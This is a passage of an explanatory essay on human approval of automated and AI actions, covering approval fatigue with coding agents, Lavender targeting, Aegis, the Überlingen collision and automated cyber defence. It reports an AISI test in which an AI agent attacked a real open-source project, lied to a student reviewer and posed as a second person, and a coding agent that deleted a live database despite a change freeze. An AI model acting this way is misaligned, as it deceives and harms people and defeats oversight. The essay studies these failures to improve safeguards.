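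Their most serious example is Lavender, an AI system that Israel reportedly used to select bombing targets in Gaza. The journalist Yuval Abraham published accounts from anonymous intelligence officers in *+972 Magazine* in April 2024. Hill and Gerras quote one officer who said he spent 20 seconds on each target, handled dozens a day and had "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval". Abraham's sources said that officers often checked only that the target was a man, although they knew the system was wrong in about one case in ten.

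The Israeli military disputed this account. It said that it does not use an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone is one, and that the system in question was a database for cross-referencing intelligence. It also said that its directives require analysts to examine each target independently. Outsiders cannot compare the testimony with the military's records. Both accounts could be partly true, since an officer might complete the required examination in 20 seconds.

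Another officer said that 36,000 targets were waiting. One person could check them all in 200 hours at 20 seconds each, and in 18,000 hours at half an hour each, so the pressure to keep checks short is obvious. But checking 60 targets a day at 20 seconds each takes only 20 minutes. Unless other duties filled the rest of the day, a lack of time does not fully explain such short checks, and somebody must have considered them sufficient.

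### What an approval rate can show

Programmers face a milder version of this with coding agents, AI programs that write software and run commands on the user's computer. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people who must approve many actions stop paying close attention to them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the agent's permission requests.

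People who approve nearly every request may still be checking carefully. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, of which ten are dangerous. A careful user who refuses all ten, and 20 harmless ones for other reasons, approves 97%. A user who refuses 30 at random also approves 97%, but will usually miss all ten dangerous requests. Telling these users apart requires knowing which requests were dangerous.

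In an Anthropic study with paid testers, the research vendor replaced one permission request partway through each session with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Testers blocked about 17% of these commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's automatic classifier, a program that decides whether to block a command, blocked 89% of the same commands, regardless of how long the session had lasted.

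The testers caught six of the 116 dangerous commands that the classifier missed. If both had reviewed every command, and either could block it, together they would have stopped 89.6% of the dangerous commands, compared with 89.0% for the classifier alone. For this task, also requiring a person's approval would have added hundreds of interruptions for almost no extra protection.

One reason to discount these results is that Anthropic was announcing a product that replaces manual approval. Another is that the testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a programmer whose files are at risk. Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. It found serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the classifier. But users had chosen their own mode, and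 people who keep manual approval may do riskier work. The company still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

Many users had already done what Hill and Gerras expect of officers. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets some commands run without approval, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission requests switched off.

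Yet users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval. They may reject a plan only because they want a different design, so this rate doesn't measure how well they spot danger. It does show that they read plans and are willing to refuse them. Plans come up less often than commands, and they concern something the user has an opinion about.

### Are people and machines better together?

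*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is a meta-analysis that pools the results of 106 experiments measuring the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. The combination did better than people alone, but on average it did worse than the better of the two alone, by a small margin (0.23 standard deviations). The losses were mostly in tasks where people had to choose among options.

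The average combines gains and losses. People did better with the AI than alone on tasks where they were better than the AI, but adding people made the result worse where the AI was better. One likely reason is that people who are good at a task can also tell when the AI's advice is wrong. The losses are a problem for approval steps in fast systems, because designers usually automate tasks that the machine already does better.

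This evidence does not settle whether human approval steps are worthwhile. The experiments ran up to 2023 with the AI systems of the time, and they mostly measured average performance. A reviewer who prevents one catastrophe could be worth having even if she slightly lowers average accuracy.

Later work from medicine is more encouraging. In a Swedish trial called MASAI, about 106,000 women had breast-cancer screening, half of them with AI support. Two radiologists normally read every scan. In the AI group, software scored each scan for risk, and usually only the highest-scoring scans went to two radiologists. In results published in 2025, screening with AI support detected 29% more cancers with 44% fewer readings. The trial did not test AI alone and involved no emergency, but its designers had decided where a person's attention would help most instead of just asking for approval at the end.

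Even careful checking can cancel the benefit of automation. Bainbridge describes a 1980 study in which a computer aid made performance worse because the operators still made every decision themselves and then also had to check the computer.

### Who takes the blame?

If the check rarely works, the person may still be useful to the organisation as someone to blame. Madeleine Clare Elish, who studies how people work with automated systems, called this position the "moral crumple zone" in a 2019 paper. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In her comparison, the operator absorbs the moral and legal responsibility when the whole system fails, which protects the technology and its makers. The Straits Times points out that blaming the person who made the final decision can also keep anyone from fixing the system.

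One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve stuck open and let cooling water escape, but a light on the control panel indicated only that the system had sent the order to close it. The operators took this to mean that the valve was closed, and later cut back the emergency cooling. Early accounts blamed the operators. The presidential commission on the accident agreed that they had made serious mistakes, but also faulted their training, procedures and the design of the control room.

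Crootof and colleagues describe how lawmakers create such positions without meaning to. They call the error the "MABA-MABA trap", after lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at", which go back to the psychologist Paul Fitts in 1951. A policymaker sees that an algorithm lacks an ability people have, so she adds a person and expects the strengths of both. But combining the two creates new problems that neither has alone, such as automation bias. Crootof and colleagues recommend regulating the whole system of person and machine, and point to railways, nuclear reactors and medical devices as fields where regulators have done so successfully.

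The 2021 draft of the European Union's AI Act has been used as an example of what to avoid. The final Act says that people who oversee high-risk systems must be able to remain aware of automation bias. That is better than ignoring the bias, but awareness may not be enough, since the drivers in the Volvo experiment also knew that their car had limits.

### A student who would not back down

In July 2026 a person's refusal did stop an AI agent. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, had given agents a hacking exercise on a simulated network, with internet access and without the filters that normally block cyberattacks. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents acted against real people or organisations in 10 of 122 runs. In the worst case, an agent running Anthropic's model Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project,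 wrongly treating this as a step towards completing the exercise. *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the model kept attacking even after being told that its targets were real.

Anyone can propose a change to an open-source project, but a maintainer must accept it before it takes effect. NDTV's *AI Agent Lied To A Student*, a Reuters story, identifies the first person to object to one such change as Sinan Can Demir, a volunteer and 24-year-old computer science student who was looking for projects to put on his CV. He posted a warning that the change contained hidden malware. The AI agent replied that it was harmless, then used a second account, in the name of a German engineer, to agree with itself and press the maintainer to accept the change.

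Demir told Reuters that the replies made him wonder if he was accusing someone wrongly. He then ran the code in his own isolated environment, according to SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent*, and asked Anthropic's chatbot Claude to help him assess it. The test and Claude both confirmed his suspicion, and he stood by it. The maintainer rejected the change for security reasons.

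Meanwhile, the staff running the test could have stopped the agent at any time, but had not noticed what it was doing. The agents' unauthorised activity began on 25 July. On 28 July an automated system alerted the security team to unusual network traffic, and they shut everything down within an hour. AISI found no harm, but said that in several cases it was only narrowly avoided and that avoiding it depended on human vigilance.

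A similar attack on human reviewers has succeeded. Over several years, someone using the name Jia Tan gained the trust of the maintainer of XZ Utils, a widely used compression tool, while other accounts, probably fake, complained that the maintainer was too slow and should share control. Jia Tan became a co-maintainer and put a back door into versions released in early 2024. A Microsoft engineer discovered it only because he was investigating why some logins took half a second too long.

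### What makes a check real?

These cases differ in more than the care people took.

| Who checked | Time available | Information to check with | Number of cases | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lavender officer, by his own account | 20 seconds spent on each | Very little | Dozens a day | "Zero added value" |
| Anthropic's testers | No stated limit | Text of the command | One dangerous command, often after dozens of requests | Stopped 13.6% |
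| Volvo drivers | Seconds | Clear view of the obstacle | One | 72% avoided it |
| Student and maintainer | Days | Student ran the code himself | One | Rejected the change |

Reviewers need time, but the testers show that time is not enough. They also need information that does not come from the machine under review. Demir could run the code, whereas the operators at Three Mile Island had a light that showed only what the system had ordered. A designer can test for this by asking what a reviewer could discover that would lead to a refusal. If a reviewer could discover nothing of that kind in the time available, the approval step only adds delay.

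Everyone in the table was formally allowed to refuse, but refusing is easier for some than for others. The maintainer lost nothing by turning down a stranger's code. A programmer who refuses a command holds up her own work, and the air traffic controllers in Dekker and Woods's study had a similar reason not to step in early. An organisation that wants people to actually refuse must accept that some refusals will prove unnecessary.

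A long queue leaves less time for each case, and the rarity of dangerous cases has a separate effect. In 2005, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had people search for tools in cluttered images, much as airport staff search for weapons. People missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when one image in a hundred did. A reviewer who sees 1,000 requests, ten of them dangerous, faces the same one-in-a-hundred rate. If a filter passes on only 30 of those requests, including nine of the dangerous ones, she has fewer to read and better reason to expect trouble, but she never sees the tenth dangerous request.

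Managers can find out whether a check works by planting errors and counting how many the reviewer catches. Bainbridge warned against making a computer fail more often to keep its operator alert, since the operator would stop trusting it. Airports avoid this problem by adding fake images of weapons to X-rays of real bags and telling the screener immediately afterwards that the image was a test.

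## How can people govern a loop before it runs?

People who check badly in a hurry may judge well at a desk a month earlier. The argument for governing in advance builds on this, and it has three premises:

1. People judge better when they have time.
2. Some actions are useful only if they come sooner than a person can think them through.
3. Urgent cases are alike enough for people to decide about a whole class of them beforehand.

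If all three are true, people should decide in advance how to handle each class of case, and a machine or a trained crew should then apply that decision. Most objections are to the third premise, which defenders often leave unstated. The person writing a rule has time to think but doesn't yet know the facts of the case, and by the time an operator knows more of them, there is no time left to think.

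Michael Santoro, a professor of management, applies the argument to weapons in an essay for the Modern War Institute. Suppose intelligence has linked a threat to a white van, and soldiers see one. They risk letting an attacker through or killing civilians, and reducing one risk increases the other. Santoro thinks commanders should choose the balance beforehand, because individuals under pressure will not choose it consistently. In the simplest version, the balance is the probability of a real threat above which acting is better. If acting on a false alarm does harm F and missing a real threat does harm M, that probability is F/(F + M). A commander who considers a needless strike nine times as bad as a missed attacker should require 90% confidence.

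Santoro would still have people at the front, watching for signs that the whole system is going wrong instead of second-guessing each decision. INSS's *Synthesized Command and Control* adds that approving the final strike comes too late. By then the software may have positioned forces and ranked targets, leaving the approver few options.

### What goes into a rule

"Close the valve if there is a leak" leaves most of the decisions open. A complete rule for the chemical plant might look like this:

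| Part | What it settles | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | What starts the action | A leak sensor reads above a set level |
| Evidence | How sure the system must be | A second sensor of a different type agrees |
| Permitted action | What the system may do | Close the valve, but never dump the batch |
| Scope | Where it may act | Only on the line with the alarm |
| Rate | How often it may act | Three closures an hour across the plant, after which it must ask |
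| Duration | How long the action lasts | 30 minutes |
| Time-out default | What happens if nobody answers by then | An orderly shutdown of the line begins |
| Stop authority | Who may halt it | Any operator on shift |
| Audit | Who checks afterwards | A safety engineer reviews every closure within a day |
| Expiry | When the rule lapses | After a year, or when anyone replaces the sensors |

The permitted action and the limits on its scope, rate and duration make up the action envelope, the set of actions a system may take without human approval. Each limit can block necessary actions as well as mistaken ones. The rate limit stops the system after three closures, whether a faulty batch of sensors has raised 40 false alarms or an explosion has damaged 40 lines.

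*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) proposes an envelope of actions that need no prior approval, for software that AI systems write, test and defend. An accountable person sets the envelope, and only people may change it. An action belongs inside it if the organisation can undo the action within a tolerable time. The machine takes those actions at once and people audit them afterwards. Other actions need approval first, and if they cannot wait for it, the machine may not take them. Ghanem would also consider how serious a mistake would be, how the time available compares with the time a competent reviewer needs, whether an independent check exists, and whether an attacker could manipulate the inputs.

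Ghanem gives the example of an AI coding agent that deleted a company's live database in 2025, even though its users had declared a freeze on changes. The vendor responded by separating development data from live data and improving its tools for undoing changes. With the data separated, an agent that ignores an instruction still can't delete live data, because it has no access to it.

Ghanem's detailed criteria allow some irreversible actions. A machine may act within an envelope if the decision is urgent and the action is either reversible or open to an independent check. He reports no experiment. He notes that physical systems, which often can't undo an action, would need separate treatment.

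### Ships that can fire on their own

Crews of the US Navy's Aegis system, which links a ship's radar, computers and missiles, set rules for it before a threat appears. Paul Scharre's *Army of None* (2018) describes these if-then rules, called doctrine statements, which can specify a target's speed, height, distance, direction and response to identification signals. The computer compares everything on the radar with the rules. When something matches, it either recommends an engagement, prepares one and waits for a person, or fires, depending on the settings the captain has approved. Published accounts use different names for these modes. The crew can also turn a key that prevents any launch.

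A captain can let the ship fire on its own at low, fast missiles but require a person to decide whether to fire at anything that might be an airliner. The people on board choose the rule for the waters they are in and can change it as the threat changes.

Human decisions with the same equipment have gone badly wrong. In 1988 the crew of the Aegis cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing 290 people. Crew members had reported that the airliner was descending towards them, but the ship's recorded data showed it climbing. Replacing a frightened crew's decision with a preset rule helps only if the people who wrote the rule chose the right evidence. A rule to fire only on descending aircraft would have prevented the attack, but a rule to fire on any approaching aircraft that ignored radio warnings would not have.

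An Aegis launch fails Ghanem's reversibility test, but a ship that waits for approval may not survive, so the safeguards have to come from a narrow trigger and tight limits. The US directive on autonomous weapons requires these weapons to complete engagements within a time and area consistent with the commander's intentions. In notes for the defence think tank CNAS (2023), Scharre points out that testing must now "provide sufficient confidence" that they will, whereas the earlier version required testing to "ensure" it.

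### Two crews with different rules

Collision avoidance in airliners depends on two crews following the same rule. On the night of the Überlingen collision, 1 July 2002, a Tupolev with 69 people on board and a Boeing 757 freighter with two pilots were both flying at 36,000 feet. FAA's *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200* reconstructs the last minute. Fifty seconds before the collision, the onboard collision avoidance system, TCAS, alerted both crews to traffic. Seven seconds later, the controller in Zurich told the Tupolev to descend. Seven seconds after that, TCAS issued commands for the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend.

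The Boeing's captain followed TCAS, the onboard collision-avoidance system. The Tupolev was already descending when its copilot objected that TCAS "says 'climb'", and the commander answered that the controller was guiding them down. The copilot repeated the objection five seconds before the aircraft collided, killing all 71 people on board the two planes.

Above 20,000 feet, TCAS issues its order when the aircraft are about 35 seconds from their closest point. The two units coordinate their orders so that one crew climbs and the other descends, but this fails if either crew does the opposite. The controller didn't know about these orders. He was alone on duty and working at two screens, with his visual conflict alert and telephones out of service. He didn't hear the Boeing's crew report their descent.

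Both crews did what their airlines had trained them to do. According to BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), the official German inquiry, one passage in the Tupolev's manual prohibited manoeuvres against a TCAS order, while others made air traffic control the main protection against collisions. The investigators thought the Tupolev crew would have followed TCAS if the controller had not spoken first.

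The Überlingen collision was therefore a failure to govern in advance as well as a bad decision in a cockpit. TCAS needed every crew to follow the same rule when it conflicted with a controller, but regulators approved it and left airlines to teach two different rules. A rule that put controllers first would not have prevented this collision, because the controller had given the Boeing no order and its crew would still have followed TCAS's instruction to descend. TCAS had to take priority because only the TCAS units were coordinating with each other. The Tupolev's copilot was able to object and did so twice, but the crew had no clear rule for resolving the disagreement.

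### A fighter that pulls itself up

Automatic ground-collision avoidance, which the US Air Force began fitting to F-16 fighters in 2014, deals with a simpler problem. The computer repeatedly calculates the path the aircraft would follow if it rolled upright and pulled up now, and compares that path with a map of the terrain. When the path is about to touch the ground or a safety margin above it, the computer flies the recovery and then hands control back. The pilot can override it. The designers ranked preventing crashes third, after doing no harm and staying out of the pilot's way, so the system acts only when an alert pilot would normally have pulled up already.

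In 2016 a trainee pilot lost consciousness in a hard turn over Arizona. His instructor shouted at him to recover, but it was the system that pulled the aircraft out of its dive. By the early 2020s, the Air Force and the manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, credited the system with saving at least ten F-16s and eleven pilots. Some of those pilots might have recovered on their own, but an unconscious pilot close to the ground probably would not have.

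This record is good evidence for an advance rule in favourable conditions. Every pilot wants to avoid the ground, the computer can predict the flight path accurately, and an unnecessary pull-up normally does little harm. There is also no opponent studying the trigger to find a way around it. Aegis crews do face such opponents, and they also have to distinguish attackers from civilians.

### When is it worth writing a rule?

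Writing a good rule takes time and may not be worthwhile for a rare decision. The legal economist Louis Kaplow analysed this in *Rules versus Standards* (1992). A speed limit is a rule, because lawmakers decide beforehand what counts as too fast. "Drive at a reasonable speed" is a standard, which leaves drivers and judges to decide in each case. A rule takes more work to write than a standard but less to apply, so it saves time overall when the same situation comes up often. If a rule takes 600 extra hours to write and saves half an hour per case, it takes 1,200 cases to recover that time.

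In urgent decisions, a rule also avoids the harm that deliberation would have caused, so it can be worth writing for far fewer cases. Any one crew rarely receives a collision-avoidance order, but the same rule serves every crew in the world. Rules are harder to justify when cases differ, because people then have to write many rules that each cover only a few cases.

The economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott gave another reason for fixed rules in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977). A government may announce that it won't protect houses on a flood plain, but once people build there, protecting the houses becomes the better choice. People who expect this will build. Suppose the houses are worth 4 to their owners, flood defences cost 10 and an unprotected flood would cost 15. Once the houses exist, the government pays 10 to avoid losing 15, and society ends up 6 worse off than if nobody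 had built. If the government had been unable to reverse its decision, people would not have expected protection and would not have built there.

A plant manager has the same problem if supervisors neglect maintenance because they expect her to delay a shutdown when a leak occurs. An automatic shutdown makes her warning believable. This argument for automation applies only when other people change their behaviour in response to what they expect, so it gives no reason to automate a response to terrain.

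### Rules for kidneys

A study of donated kidneys shows how people might choose which cases to leave to rules. US agencies offer each kidney to patients in a fixed order while the kidney deteriorates. Nearly 30% of kidneys recovered in 2023 went unused. An agency can depart from the order to place a difficult kidney sooner, but this is unfair to patients nearer the top of the list.

*When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (Pollack, Daillak and colleagues, 2026) uses past records to estimate the chance that a patient would accept a kidney within the first 100 offers. It treats keeping a difficult kidney on the list as twice as harmful as skipping the list needlessly. By the formula above, the program should skip the list when that chance is below two-thirds. The program uses two simple models, and each recommends an action only if its whole 99% confidence range lies on one side of that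 threshold. If neither recommends an action, or they recommend opposite actions, the program defers the case.

The program decided 93.5% of 21,574 test cases and deferred the rest. A second step reviewed the 113 rules behind those decisions against medical research. It recommended keeping 62 rules ("decide"), sending the cases under 43 to physicians ("defer") and considering the opposite action for eight ("deviate"). Six of those eight concerned kidneys with acute injury. The program had learned to treat these as hard to place, but some recent studies suggest that they can last as long as other kidneys. Doctors could realistically check 113 rules within days, but not thousands of urgent cases one by one.

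The study used only past cases, a language model did the review, and a more complex model stood in for the experts on the deferred cases. The program also seems to have kept some of the hardest decisions instead of deferring them. When only one of its simple models made a confident prediction, that prediction was correct in 57% or 61% of cases, depending on the model. The complex model was right in 70% of the cases the program deferred.

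### When nobody foresaw the case

Advance rules work worst in situations that the people who wrote them did not imagine. The usual remedy is to let the machine act only within preset limits and refer everything else to a person. For example, INSS's *Losing the Loop* recommends mandatory human checkpoints at set thresholds. Santoro also asks why one person under extreme pressure should handle a new situation better than a model trained on extensive data. The question is fair, but the person may at least notice that something is odd and hold back.

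Escalation fails if the machine treats an unfamiliar case as an ordinary one. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a paper from the advocacy group ARI, warns that machine-learning systems can give confident wrong answers outside the conditions they were trained for, and that neither current systems nor their operators reliably detect this. Operators also need to learn how to supervise surprising behaviour. An article in War on the Rocks complains that aircraft manuals and Pentagon policies teach them only to approve or veto actions that follow from programmed rules.

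Even a correct escalation may take too long. In *We Need AI Systems That Can Govern Themselves*, published in Communications of the ACM, the engineer Rahul Chandel argues for building compliance rules into software, because legal reviews had held up his messaging platform for weeks. A reader objected that this puts governance inside the software it should govern. Chandel replied that people would write the rules and that the software would stop and refer complex cases to an expert. Stopping for an expert works when a decision can wait, as with a suspicious payment, but not when a missile is incoming.

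The Überlingen collision also involved an unforeseen case. A German controller's conflict alert went off two minutes before the planes collided, but his calls to Zurich did not get through. He could have broadcast a warning on the emergency frequency, but regulations required him to coordinate with the controller in charge, which made sense only if that controller could be reached.

### Rules that go out of date

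The kidney rules show how a rule can preserve an old practice after the evidence has changed. An expiry date forces somebody to review a rule, because it lapses unless a person renews it. But a reviewer with a hundred renewals due may approve them as carelessly as a programmer approves commands. A lapse can also be dangerous. If the TCAS rule expired overnight, crews would be back where they were in 2002. Expiry dates therefore suit permissions for a machine to act better than protective duties that everyone relies on. A change of sensor, software or opponent should also prompt a review, whatever the date.

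Reviews can be slow even after a clear warning. Near Yaizu in January 2001, two airliners nearly collided because one crew followed the controller and the other followed TCAS. Japanese investigators' recommendations reached the International Civil Aviation Organization a few weeks after the Überlingen collision, and the organization's stronger rules took effect in November 2003. Regulators published the improved TCAS logic in 2008.

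### One mistake, many times

A shared rule also spreads its author's mistakes. Suppose engineers at 100 plants each have a 5% chance of misjudging a new kind of alarm, independently of one another. On average, five will get it wrong. If all the plants instead use one rule with a 5% chance of being wrong, usually none will get it wrong, but one time in 20 all 100 will. The average number of mistakes is the same, but the shared rule risks disaster at every plant at once.

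Rehearsal can expose such mistakes before the rule takes effect. People can run the rule on past cases and simulations, then try it at one plant before the other 99. The value of rehearsal depends on who designs the tests. Suppose 10% of a team's rules contain an error, and the testers miss 20% of errors that outsiders have planted. If the testers' failures are independent of the team's, 2% of all the rules will be faulty and still pass. But if the testers think like the team and miss half of its errors, 5% will. Ghanem proposes measuring the ratio of the second figure to the first, here 2.5, instead of assuming that a separate team provides an independent check.

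In 2003 a US Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado, killing both crew members, after its system classified the jet as a missile that homes in on radars. The British inquiry found that the classification criteria were too broad because they were based on many such missiles around the world instead of the threat from Iraq. A rehearsal might have revealed this, but only if someone had thought to include friendly jets on realistic flight paths. John Hawley, who worked with Patriot for more than 35 years, writes in CNAS's *Patriot Wars* that he has become less optimistic about using such automation safely. He thinks the technology may be easier to fix than the people and organisations around it.

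### Who answers for the rule?

The person who writes a rule may be far away, or in another job, when it leads to a death. Ghanem responds by proposing a named owner who sets the policy, accepts the remaining risk and is independent of the team that builds the system. Santoro would extend to designers and buyers the distinction the military already makes between honest mistakes, negligence and deliberate wrongdoing. An engineer who ignored a known fault would then be held more responsible than one who followed sound procedures.

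Naming the person responsible is of little use without a standard to judge them by. The Cove, an Australian Army site, reports that published Australian doctrine has not set one for commanders who act on an AI recommendation in under 90 seconds. A similar problem arises for the owner of a rule. If she accepts a 2% error rate and the system stays within it, she has approved the deaths it causes, and someone has to decide whether her approval was reasonable.

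After the Überlingen collision, a Swiss court convicted four employees of the air traffic control company, including managers. The BFU had found that the company had tolerated one-person night shifts for years. Responsibility for the conflicting instructions on using TCAS was harder to assign, because international bodies, national authorities, a manufacturer and the airlines had each written some of them. Naming an owner for each document would still have left nobody responsible for contradictions between documents.

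## Should cyber defences act without waiting for approval?

Cyber defences should take some actions without waiting for approval, mainly ones that affect a single machine and are quick to undo. Many people in the security industry want to go further, because they think AI now lets attackers move faster than any reviewer. An opinion piece in The Cipher Brief, a national security publication, argues that a review step that felt prudent in 2020 now ensures defeat in some situations. Its author still wants people to make most defence decisions, but thinks the trade-off between speed and review has changed in cyber defence.

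### How long do defenders have?

When somebody discloses a software flaw, users of the software need to install a fix before attackers exploit the flaw. The Zero Day Clock, a website created by Sergej Epp of the security company Sysdig, tracks how long they have. According to Tom's Hardware, the average time fell from nearly a year in 2021 to just over a day in 2026. The newsletter Resilient Cyber gives the site's medians as 771 days for 2018, 84 days for 2021, six days for 2023 and four hours for 2024. The site predicts that the time will fall to one minute by 2028.

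That prediction deserves little weight. According to its method page, the site fits an exponential curve to the yearly medians, and such a curve can only keep falling. The result also depends heavily on which years are used. A curve through the medians for 2018 and 2021 gives 11 hours in 2028, while one through the medians for 2023 and 2024 gives about a hundredth of a second.

The historical figures have problems too. Jericho (2026) points out in *Zero Day Clock* that the site of that name defines the gap in two ways. One ends when attackers use the flaw, and the other when an exploit, a program that takes advantage of the flaw, becomes available. Researchers often publish exploits as demonstrations, so an exploit can be available without any attack. According to the site's method page, the calculation counts demonstration code, but a disclaimer that Jericho quotes says it is left out. Jericho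 works on a rival database, which lists 89 flaws that attackers used before disclosure in 2024, while the Zero Day Clock lists 320.

Recent years also look worse than they are because the slower attacks on recently published flaws haven't happened yet, as the security vendor StackHawk acknowledges. Suppose attackers will eventually exploit 100 flaws published on the same day, 40 of them within a week and the other 60 evenly over three years. After three years, the median time from publication to first attack is six months. After one year, only 60 of the flaws have been attacked and the median is less than a week, although attackers are no faster.

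Bonhomme and Dulaunoy (2026), of the Luxembourg computer incident response centre CIRCL, used open records to study 3,758 flaws with evidence of exploitation in *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?*. Where that evidence came after disclosure, the median gap was 298 days. This is much longer than the four-hour figure, but about two-thirds of their exploitation dates show only when a catalogue listed the flaw, which can be years after the first attack. Their figure also combines flaws from many years. The true gap is therefore probably somewhere between four hours and 298 days, and public data isn't good enough to narrow that range much.

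Other figures suggest that some attacks are very fast but most are not. Charrier and Weiner, at Google, tracked 138 exploited flaws from 2023. Attackers used 97 of them as zero-days, before a patch was available. StackHawk reports that attackers exploited 12% of the others within a day of the patch and 56% within a month. Penligent, another vendor, quotes data for the first half of 2026 showing that attackers had used 23% of exploited flaws by the day of disclosure. But only about 1.4% of newly published flaws were confirmed to have been exploited, though this share will rise as people discover more attacks.

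AI also helps defenders. In April 2026 Anthropic gave a group of large US firms early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model good at finding software flaws. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) compared these firms with Chinese firms that could not use it. The firms with access more than doubled the number of flaws they disclosed, and vendors took no longer to fix them. The share of disclosed flaws exploited within a month fell by about two-thirds, from 1.4%, mostly because the firms disclosed more flaws while the number exploited didn't change. However, Anthropic chose the participating firms, and a vendor's fix does not protect users who haven't installed it.

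These intervals do not show that human approval makes defenders late. Suppose a manager takes an hour to approve a patch. If attackers need a day to exploit the flaw, she uses 4% of the available time, and if they need four hours, she uses 25%. If they exploit it before a patch exists, she has no patch to approve yet. Mosk cites research that found a median wait of nine days for a patch after somebody detects such an attack. An hour of approval is about half a percent of that. Approval time matters much more once an intruder is inside a network and moving between machines.

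### The disagreement at RSAC

In March 2026, speakers at RSAC, a large security conference, discussed whether to keep people in the loop. IT Brew's *Will humans always be in the loop?* reports that Francis deSouza, who runs security products at Google Cloud, thought human approval was too slow for many defence processes when the attacker is an AI agent. Emma Smith, Vodafone's global security chief, said her team relies least on controls that depend on human behaviour, and that a human in the loop would not work in the long term for large operations. DeSouza's concern is how long each approval takes, while Smith's is partly how many approvals people can handle. Shaun Khalfan, PayPal's security chief, said his company had already given up human-led defence in some "high-confidence use cases".

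Erez Yalon, of the security company Checkmarx, found it hard to consider removing people completely. Many organisations tell him their security is not mature enough to support more staff, and he thinks such organisations are not ready to let AI control it either. David Boda, of the British building society Nationwide, would not let an agent lead his defences today, but he wants to make that possible later because he expects organised crime to adopt the technology.

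The two sides are closer than deSouza's language suggests. Khalfan has automated only some cases, and Boda objects only for now. DeSouza sells security products, so Smith and Khalfan, who have to deal with the results, are more persuasive advocates. But IT Brew's account includes no measurements from either side.

Randall Degges, of the software security company Snyk, proposed that companies log an AI's decisions, have a person review whether they would have made the same ones, and remove the person as agreement approaches 100%. This is better than guessing, but the agreement rate treats all disagreements alike. A system that agrees with its reviewer 99% of the time may be wrong mostly about the most important servers. Automation bias will also inflate the rate unless the reviewer decides before seeing the AI's answer. Even 100 agreements in a row could easily occur with a true disagreement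 rate of 1%.

In June, Amazon's Eric Brandwine argued against approval for a different reason, approval fatigue, according to The Next Web's *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing because humans stop paying attention*. The Executive Brief's *Amazon Security's Eric Brandwine says humans in the loop fail* reports that he would replace approval with "accountability end to end". Whoever gives an agent a task remains responsible for what it does, and the logs record which agent acted for whom. This gives people a reason to set tasks carefully, but it does not stop a mistaken action already under way.

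### Faster containment of fewer attacks

*Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026) compared human and automatic responses in a simulated company with 200 employees and 343 devices, modelled on Google's published descriptions of its systems. The simulation included 73 attacks, along with harmless events that looked suspicious, such as an engineer using emergency access during an outage.

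Detection software combined weak signals into about 76 alerts a day. A language model read each alert and judged it malicious, benign or in need of review. Canale simulated what would happen if a person reviewed every alert, with delays based on working hours. He compared this with an automatic policy, which isolated the affected machine or account at once if the model was at least 80% confident the activity was malicious. The policy closed alerts the model judged benign and sent the rest to a person.

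| | A person reviews every alert | Automatic containment |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks contained, out of 73 | 32 | 17 |
| Median time to contain | 28.7 minutes | 8.9 minutes |
| Human reviews per day | 76 | 6 |
| Automatic actions per day | None | 16, of which 2 hit harmless activity |

The detection software caught only 39 of the attacks, so neither policy could do anything about the other 34. The automatic policy contained fewer of the detected attacks than the other policy did because its model could also dismiss alerts. Of about 76 alerts a day, the system acted on 16 and sent 6 to a person, so it must have closed roughly 54 that nobody looked at. This saved reviewers a lot of work, but some of the closed alerts were about real attacks. When Canale tested two models on the same alerts, one model's "benign" verdicts left 17 of the detected attacks with no open alert, and the other's left 12.

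Whether 17 quick containments are better than 32 slow ones depends on what attackers do if nobody stops them. This comparison assumes that damage builds up steadily, that the medians are also averages, and that human reviewers would also have contained the 17 attacks that were contained automatically. With human review, the 32 attacks do 918 minutes of damage. With automatic containment, 17 attacks do 151 minutes of damage and the other 15 continue. Automatic containment is better only if those 15 would end on their own within about 51 minutes on average, but an unnoticed intruder has little reason to leave. Automatic containment would also be better against attacks that do all their damage in the first 15 minutes, because a typical human review would come too late.

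Human review also takes more work, since the extra 70 reviews a day would take almost six hours at five minutes each. Requiring 95% confidence reduced mistaken actions from 2 to 1.3 a day, but the system then took only 14 actions a day.

A company could let the model isolate machines at once but not close alerts, so that a person reviews every other alert. Staff would have to review about 60 alerts a day, but the model could no longer close an alert about a real attack by mistake. Canale did not simulate that policy, though he did test a better detection system with an action envelope that limited which alerts the model could close. Over three simulated periods, this system detected 127 of 209 attacks, and 102 of them reached human analysts whatever the model decided. The model, Gemini 4, wrongly closed alerts for none of the other 25 and reduced false alarms from 17.8 to 5.8 a day. In three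 new periods it wrongly closed alerts for four attacks, so the limits helped but did not make the model safe to rely on.

### What the simulation leaves out

Canale's company faces about 49 attacks a day, which he acknowledges is far more than a real company would face. If attacks were 100 times rarer and harmless activity stayed the same, the automatic policy would still isolate two harmless users or machines a day, but only about one real attacker a week. Fourteen of every 15 isolations would be mistakes. An experienced team would probably switch such a system off or ignore it.

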